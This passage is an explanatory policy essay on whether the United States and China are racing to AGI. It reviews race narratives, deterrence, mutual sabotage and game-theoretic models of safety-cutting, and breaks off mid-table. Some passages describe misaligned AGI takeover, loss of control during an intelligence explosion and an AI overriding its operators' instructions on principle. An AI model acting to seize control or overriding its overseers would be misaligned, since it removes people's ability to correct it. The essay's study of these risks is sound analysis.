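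In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. Amadori and colleagues quote his point that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, and many of its most prominent promoters stand to gain from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly between American companies.

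In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published an article based largely on their research. The article traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

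Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright rules for training data.

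Companies have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the idea that the United States is racing China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tight export controls because China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China so that American technology wins. Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The belief in a race therefore can't explain which policy Washington chooses, and it helps to ask which companies have influence with the government at the time.

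Some people spread the idea for reasons other than profit. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces the idea of using computing power as a chokepoint partly to people who worked on AI alignment. Some of them supported export controls because they feared what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands. Transformer names two research organizations that helped shape Biden's policy and discloses that its main funder had funded both.

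The thesis is more convincing as an account of how Washington came to believe in the race than as proof that there is no race, since a company can profit from a true warning. "Almost exclusively" Western is also a bit too strong. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares American and Chinese reactions to DeepSeek and finds that Xinhua, China's state news agency, celebrated R1 as an arrival out of nowhere (横空出世) that had put China in front. Edelman believes that companies and officials exploit the idea of a race more in the United States, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it is a political and economic imperative.

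Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues also published their main arguments before Alibaba set out its plans in September 2026. Those plans weaken the claim that only American companies are racing to AGI, but do little to weaken the claim that the Chinese government has not joined the race.

### How a false belief can come true

A false belief that a rival is racing can become true within a few years because people act on it. In the trust game described earlier, each country does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back too. Suppose both put that chance at 60%, so both hold back. Then American companies convince Washington that China is racing, the American estimate falls to 40%, and the United States starts to race. Chinese officials see this, lower their own estimate almost to zero, and race too. American analysts now find real evidence that China is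 racing, which makes the original warning look correct even though it was false when the companies gave it.

Once a race is under way, it is very hard to tell whether the warnings of one were correct or caused it, because nobody can observe what China would have done if the United States had held back.

Liu and Widder describe part of this cycle using the slowed-down Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used. American officials concluded that the export controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and that restrictions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Each government treated the chips as a reason to continue its own policy.

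The cycle also changes who wins arguments inside each country. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan, which opened with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Another example is Amodei's essay of September 2026, which argued for a global slowdown but also for keeping advanced chips from China. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and readers in Beijing could easily see the proposal as a request that China stay in second place.

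Even people who don't believe in AGI can keep the cycle going. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some officials will want to win because they expect superintelligence, while others will consider it a fantasy but still want to lead in AI as an important, ordinary technology. Both groups may vote for the same data centres and export controls. A rival sees only these measures, so it can't tell which group it is dealing with.

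Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that as American restrictions tighten, China may look for leverage outside AI, possibly around Taiwan. A piece in Lawfare raises a different objection to racing, that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a country running ahead often speeds up its competitors. If so, American haste could bring a Chinese AGI closer even without changing China's intentions.

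Supporters of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. If so, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a false belief that they are racing does no harm because both would have raced anyway. The Chinese government's behaviour so far doesn't fit this very well. American officials have treated AI as a race for years and have restricted China's chips since 2022, yet Beijing still has no visible AGI project. But Beijing may only be waiting until it has enough chips.

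### One race or two

Several analysts think the two countries are running different races. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders believe strongly in AI but not in AGI as the goal. They want AI in factories, hospitals and schools. Rapley compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

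This account fits the facts better than the idea of a single race does. It explains why China's plans contain so little about AGI, why its government encourages companies to give models away, and why China, which has the second-best AI in the world, has not gathered its chips in one place. It also explains why American companies spend so much to reach capabilities that few customers have asked for yet.

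But the goals of companies and governments differ more clearly than those of the two countries. The leading companies in both countries are trying to build the most capable models, with far more money on the American side, and Alibaba has announced that it is aiming for superintelligence. Both governments mostly want the economic benefits. The White House's 2025 plan is largely about adoption and exports, much like China's, although some American officials have also wanted to reach AGI first.

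The two races also overlap. A data centre that serves Chinese factories can also train a frontier model, and cheap Chinese models compete with American ones in Europe and Africa. Edelman reports that some American companies privately use Chinese models because they cost 5% as much. China could therefore move from one race to the other without starting from nothing. The clearest signs of such a move would be an order for companies to pool their chips or a sudden end to open model releases.

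## The argument for getting there first

The case for building AGI before a rival does has four main premises.

1. Whoever builds AGI first may gain a decisive advantage.
2. A rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
3. The leader can spend part of its lead on safety.
4. The leader can reach the goal without provoking an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that supporters usually assume AGI is feasible fairly soon and that some rival is racing towards it or probably will. The paper defines racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about advanced AI. A racing country refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow other countries' developers. A country can therefore want a strong AI industry and modern armed forces without racing.

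### Could the first country dominate the rest?

The main reason to expect a decisive advantage is the intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared very powerful AI to a new country of 10 million Nobel Prize winners. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suppose that a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

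A small lead grows only if each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to design its next generation of AI, and each new generation halves the time needed for the one after it. The leader's next four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total. At that point, a rival that started a year later is still working on its first. But if every generation takes 12 months, the leader is never more than one generation ahead.

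Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to signs that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, which makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to pull away. They accept that better algorithms might not have the same limit.

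Even in the fast case, the rival is only a year behind and will go through the same generations of AI unless the leader stops it. The leader therefore has one year to turn better AI into power over its rival.

A decisive advantage would be hard to gain over a country with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that it would have to overcome the rival's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might do this by locating mobile missile launchers on land and nuclear submarines at sea, making the ocean "transparent". A near-perfect missile defence could then stop any missiles that survived a first strike. They also describe a lesser advantage that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

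In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by the American think tank RAND, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear state. He points out that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 separate targets would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99%, it would need a 99.99% chance with each.

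The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, keeping its command computers off outside networks, and choosing between plans by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict. It could move its missile submarines to large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. A perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived some other way, and Fearon suggests that a desperate country might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

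Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do. It has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made the American economy many times larger, North Korea would still be dangerous to invade.

His argument works best if AI improves gradually, because the defender then has time to respond. Some of his countermeasures would take years to build, but a country facing an intelligence explosion might have only months. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers the idea fanciful. He thinks people can't usefully discuss policy if they may credit AI with any power they like. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. Both points are fair, and they justify the word "may"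 in the premise but not a stronger word.

A leader might also fail to keep its advantage to itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29. To get far ahead, it would have to stop rivals from stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the AI companies' cybersecurity at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level means holding off the most determined operations of the best-equipped states. China's shortage of chips to run a stolen model gives the United States some protection.

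A country also needs factories and armies to turn better AI into military power. Bauschard (2026) observes in *The Race to What?* that however well a model does on a test, someone still has to find the minerals for AI-driven drones, build the parts and train the units that use them. AGI could even weaken the country that builds it. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how the United States or China might lose influence through AGI as well as gain it.

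### Would a rival's victory be much worse?

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, contains a recent version of this premise. Bauschard quotes him as seeing "grave danger" for Americans and everyone else if China takes the lead. Amodei gives two reasons: projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that he believes American companies are carefully preventing, and if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position, arguing that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules for it.

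The strongest reason to fear an authoritarian victory is that it might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. AI could do much of their work without refusing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this moral argument from one based on national self-interest. Any foreign country with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, whatever its form of government. The self-interested argument is therefore just as persuasive in Beijing as in Washington, and if both governments accept it, both will race.

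Victory could also endanger the winner's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system could defeat the armed forces of other great powers, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. These people might be company leaders, the head of a government project or members of the security services. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), raises the problem of how Congress could oversee such a group, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. One corrupt official or successful hacker might be enough to end American democracy.

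Designers might be able to reduce this danger. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligent system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. But people would first have to agree on those principles and on who could change them. A secret crash programme would leave little time for that and give the public no say.

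An American victory would still be less bad than a Chinese one, because the United States has elections, independent courts and a free press, which give it a better chance of restraining whoever controls the system. But comparing only the two victories repeats the mistake of the British railway memorandum of 1903, which left out the possibility that neither side would build. If an American victory had a 30% chance of ending in dictatorship and a Chinese victory a 90% chance, an American would rightly prefer the American victory, but might much prefer a world in which neither country could dominate the other.

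### Spending a lead on safety

Many people who want to race agree that AGI could be dangerous. They argue that someone will build it anyway, and that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his 2024 essays. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He wanted the United States to compete fiercely now and then "cash in" part of its lead during the intelligence explosion by putting extra work into alignment. The United States could then use its position of strength to lead the creation of an international safety regime.

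Amodei is willing to slow down sooner. But according to Bauschard's summary of his essay, he thinks democracies can slow their AI development only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing further could let those projects pull ahead.

Both men treat a lead as something to build up now and use later. Amodei's company, Anthropic, wants the US government to protect that lead with export controls. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also urged the government to act faster than it had under Biden (Chhabra, 2025).

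A developer with a lead has a good reason to save it for when its systems are more advanced. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, because what they learn from weaker ones may not carry over. Advanced systems could also do some of the research. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, a six-month lead would allow five years' worth of work at today's pace. But the developer would be relying on AI systems to help with the research before it knew whether they were aligned.

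The American lead is more than two years when measured by the largest data centres, but only some months when measured by models. If the lead in models is the one that matters, the United States has little lead time to use.

The leader also has to know how large its lead is. Suppose American officials think they are eight months ahead, but the true figure could be anywhere from three to thirteen. If they refuse to take any chance of falling behind, they can give up only three months of their lead. If a Chinese spy then steals their best model, they may have no lead left. As the missile gap showed, a mistake about a rival's progress can last a long time.

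Racing can also shorten the time available for safety work by more than the lead it gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Suppose a country would reach AGI in six years at an ordinary pace, but by racing gets there in three with a lead of six months. If it spends the whole lead on safety, it has had three and a half years to prepare instead of six. Supporters of racing can reply that the rival would have got there in three and a half years anyway, but that depends on whether the rival would have raced if the leader had not.

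Whoever is ahead must also decide to use the lead to pause for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, while other research makes the developer's AI more capable. If the AI is about to become too capable to handle safely, the developer has to stop making it more capable until safety research catches up, and a test that reveals the danger is of little use if the developer can't stop.

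A country that has raced for years may find it especially hard to stop. The officials in charge will have told everyone that delay could be fatal, and will have promoted people who agreed with them. The lead over China also doesn't belong to any one company, and a company that pauses alone may only let its American competitors overtake it. To use the national lead to slow down, the government would have to make all its leading companies slow down together.

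Amodei has recognized part of this difficulty. In Quartz's summary of his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", the prize is so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would step in, noting that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

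Even if the leader used its entire lead to work on alignment, that would address only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI might kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm.

- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- Someone uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions brings down the systems that society depends on.
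- People gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any takeover.

Suppose each of these dangers had an independent 3% chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be 14%, and a perfect solution to alignment would reduce it only to 11%. The real figures are unknown, and some of the dangers may be linked. But several of them require laws and treaties, which AI can't speed up much.

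### Would rivals let the leader win?

In 1945 the United States could finish the atomic bomb without fear that another country would bomb Los Alamos. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would try to sabotage the project. If the country kept control of its superintelligence, it would threaten its rivals' survival, and if it lost control, it would endanger everyone.

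They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by secretly degrading the training of an AI system. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each country would know that the others could do this, so none would make an all-out attempt to win. In one partial precedent, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

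Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already close to this position. They use this to argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites would easily spot and missiles could easily hit. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that countries make clear what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside. They don't want countries to stop competing altogether, and they favour more American production of chips and drones.

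If this theory is right, a country that races openly will probably fail. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out problems with mutual sabotage. Better algorithms and cheaper chips will eventually let developers build very capable AI without enormous data centres, and sabotage can't stop that progress. Defences may also improve until cyberattacks no longer work. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside.

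The theory also requires the leader in the race to believe that its rivals consider its project intolerable and would act to stop it. A president who regards superintelligence as science fiction, for example, won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't entirely reject deterrence, because it might allow time for safety research and negotiation. They can't tell whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

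Several writers doubt that a rival would attack at all. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that an attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then steal the results and put them to use faster. In that case, wrecking the American project would defeat China's purpose. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

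Drawing partly on a RAND working paper about preventive attack, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a comparable gamble would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

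Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government that believes otherwise could still attack. The country ahead in the race can try to prevent this by hardening its data centres, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rivals, but each option has a drawback. Strong security slows down research, and it is hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance would mean showing rivals some of the work, which a racing country wants to keep secret.

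Contributors to the RAND collection also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when each side can easily misjudge the other. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks haste is the danger because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is one of the few that treat racing as good for peace, but it would apply only if both countries were unusually open.

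### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman combine these objections into one argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They then try to show that anyone who believes these things should be afraid to race.

A country racing to build advanced AI first would face three dangers in turn. Its rivals might go to war to stop it. If they didn't, it might lose control of the AI. If it kept control, the people in charge of the AI might end democracy at home.

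According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. First, China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, which would be very hard because of the electricity, chips and well-known researchers it would need. Third, China might expect to win and so have no reason to attack, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work.

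Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the American project's results, it can keep up, and the project brings no decisive advantage. If the United States keeps China's spies out, China has a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

If advanced AI would give its builder a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage, it would have to improve very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to test whether safety methods still work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if anyone starts a full-speed intelligence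 explosion.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials believe there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. But if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, they would do better not to build it.

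One promising way out of the trap is that AI might give the leader a large advantage in trade and conventional war without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and the system might be less dangerous to its makers. But the country in second place would survive and could catch up. The advantage would therefore be worth competing for, but it wouldn't justify a substantial risk of catastrophe.

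### What the conclusion depends on

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how doubts about the premises change the game. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing usually have in mind and revise it three times. The figures below are one country's payoffs, and as before, only their order matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
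|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing alone no longer better |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust game |

The dangers of a race don't change the game in the second row. Both countries are worse off if they race, but each still does better by racing whatever the other does. The incentive weakens only when the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 3.

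Two further changes to the payoffs would strengthen the case against racing. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so the dangers in the second row should lower the payoff for racing alone too. And if a decisive advantage is doubtful, the country that holds back alone should get more than 0. The last row is easier to question, because the figure of 5 depends on the two countries being able to cooperate on safety and check each other's promises.

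Katzke and Futerman also end with a trust game, but they give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. By the earlier method, a country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final figures, the chance must be more than one in three. The thresholds differ because Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a higher payoff (10 instead of 5) and racing alone a lower one (2 instead of 3), though nobody has measured either payoff.

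In all of these tables, racing is the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, so neither pair of authors proves that a country should hold back in that case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still decline to endorse racing, because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. They also consider it unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race, since a country can influence what its rival does.

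The case for racing depends on three of the premises, whatever one thinks about AI safety. If the first AGI brings no decisive advantage, a country can survive coming second. If a rival's victory would be no worse than its own, it has little reason to hurry. And if rivals would destroy the project before it succeeded, racing is pointless. The claim about using a lead to work on safety matters only if there is a real chance of losing control of AGI, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei both believe there is.

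That claim is the weakest of the four. It requires a lead that is long, well measured and safe from theft, and a government willing to make its own companies wait. The premise that rivals would let the leader win is also weak, because it becomes less plausible as the prize gets larger. A decisive advantage is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely against a country with nuclear weapons. The premise about a rival's victory is the most convincing, at least for people who live in democracies, but it doesn't establish how much risk they should accept to win.

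Most of these objections don't rule out a more modest policy. The United States could keep its advantage in chips, protect its models from theft and match Chinese military technology without trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. Bauschard, a critic of Amodei's argument, agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

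## Why competitors cut safety

A country or company that has decided to race must still decide how careful to be. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to explain why competition can make competitors careless, even though an AI disaster would hurt whoever caused it. In most of these models, each competitor rationally weighs the danger it adds against a better chance of winning, but the total danger can still be very high.

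### The leader is only as safe as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

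A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e. The second team is indifferent between winning and losing when

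s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s = Δ/e

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If the leader were any safer, the second team would cut its precautions and win, and if it were less safe, it would be taking unnecessary risks.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 at that enmity, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team and losing only 0.3, so it would cut safety to win. When the leader's safety is 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader can take every precaution without being overtaken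 only if enmity is 0.2 or lower.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but the e in this calculation is the second team's, not the leader's. Even a leader with no ill will would accept an 80% chance of disaster if its rival dreaded losing enough, because the rival would be even more dangerous if it won. A leader that wants to be more careful could therefore try to convince its rival that losing would not be so bad.

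### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues find the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability matter more than cutting safety, so races are safer. When µ is close to 0, teams take no precautions. The table applies their formulas to a race with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
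|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the leader's lead. With two teams, the leader is ahead by a third of µ on average, but with five it is ahead by only a sixth. Extra teams make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

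Teams may cut safety more when they know more about capabilities. In the two-team race, suppose neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and both start with full safety. A team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its AI works only 90% of the time. Its expected payoff drops slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, so it keeps full safety. If the teams learn that they are almost equally capable, each knows that a tiny cut in safety would decide the race, and they keep undercutting each other until almost no safety is left.

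Real AI companies know a good deal about their own systems, so the top row of the table is mainly a benchmark. Whether companies and countries should know about each other's progress is a more practical question, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the answer depends on enmity. When enmity and µ are both low, a race in which teams know every team's capability can be safer than one in which they know only their own.

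### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first one wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the earlier model.

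More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution increases a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. In one example with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer below that. Openness could do harm if more computing power reliably produces better AI, because the race may then be decisive, but it is more likely to help if progress depends on unpredictable ideas.

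Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and governments spent far more. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that safety then suffered, citing the decision to run the first test despite Teller's fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. This is weak evidence, because Bethe had already calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

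The missile gap has been cited as an example of a state hurrying because it wrongly believed it was behind. The United States did hurry, but building more missiles doesn't necessarily mean building them less safely.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. Each state then gains less from its own care, because its rival's carelessness could still cause a disaster. If enmity is 1 and both states matter equally for safety, the safety level they choose when neither knows its own or its rival's capability can fall by half.

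### Desperate laggards and safer technology

States can also wait to use a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. Waiting has a reward because a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without any danger.

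In this model, a laggard that catches up can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on the level of enmity and how likely its weaker technology is to work. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because it gives the laggard a realistic chance of winning. If enmity is high and the weaker technology might well succeed, the laggard uses it before understanding it properly. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. Catching up reduces the danger in this case, because the laggard can achieve the same power more safely. The leader may also rush, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

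American export controls on chips would reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to try to catch up, but increase it if they left China close enough to gamble on cutting safety. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to manage the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

Safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and a state that holds back from its most powerful version runs a 5% risk of disaster each time it uses the technology. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20%, neither state uses it before mastering it. If the risk is below about 17%, both states always use it. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore persuade both states to switch to the most powerful version, raising the risk each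 state runs per use from 5% to 16%. Further research would then reduce the danger, because both states would already be using that version.

Economists call this risk compensation. Bitter rivals are willing to use their most powerful technology even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to help them than to tempt them to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially. This complicates the argument that rivals should share what they learn about alignment. But nobody knows where thresholds like 17% and 20% lie outside a model, so a researcher who waits may withhold a finding that would have prevented a disaster.

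### How unsafe behaviour spreads

Competitors may just copy whoever is doing well, without calculating at all. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population by imitation. Safe developers advance at a speed of 1, and unsafe developers at a higher speed, s. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned.

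Suppose the prize is large and close, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and p is 60%. The table shows what a developer earns per round of the race, where 1 is what a safe developer would earn by winning the whole prize.

| Developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

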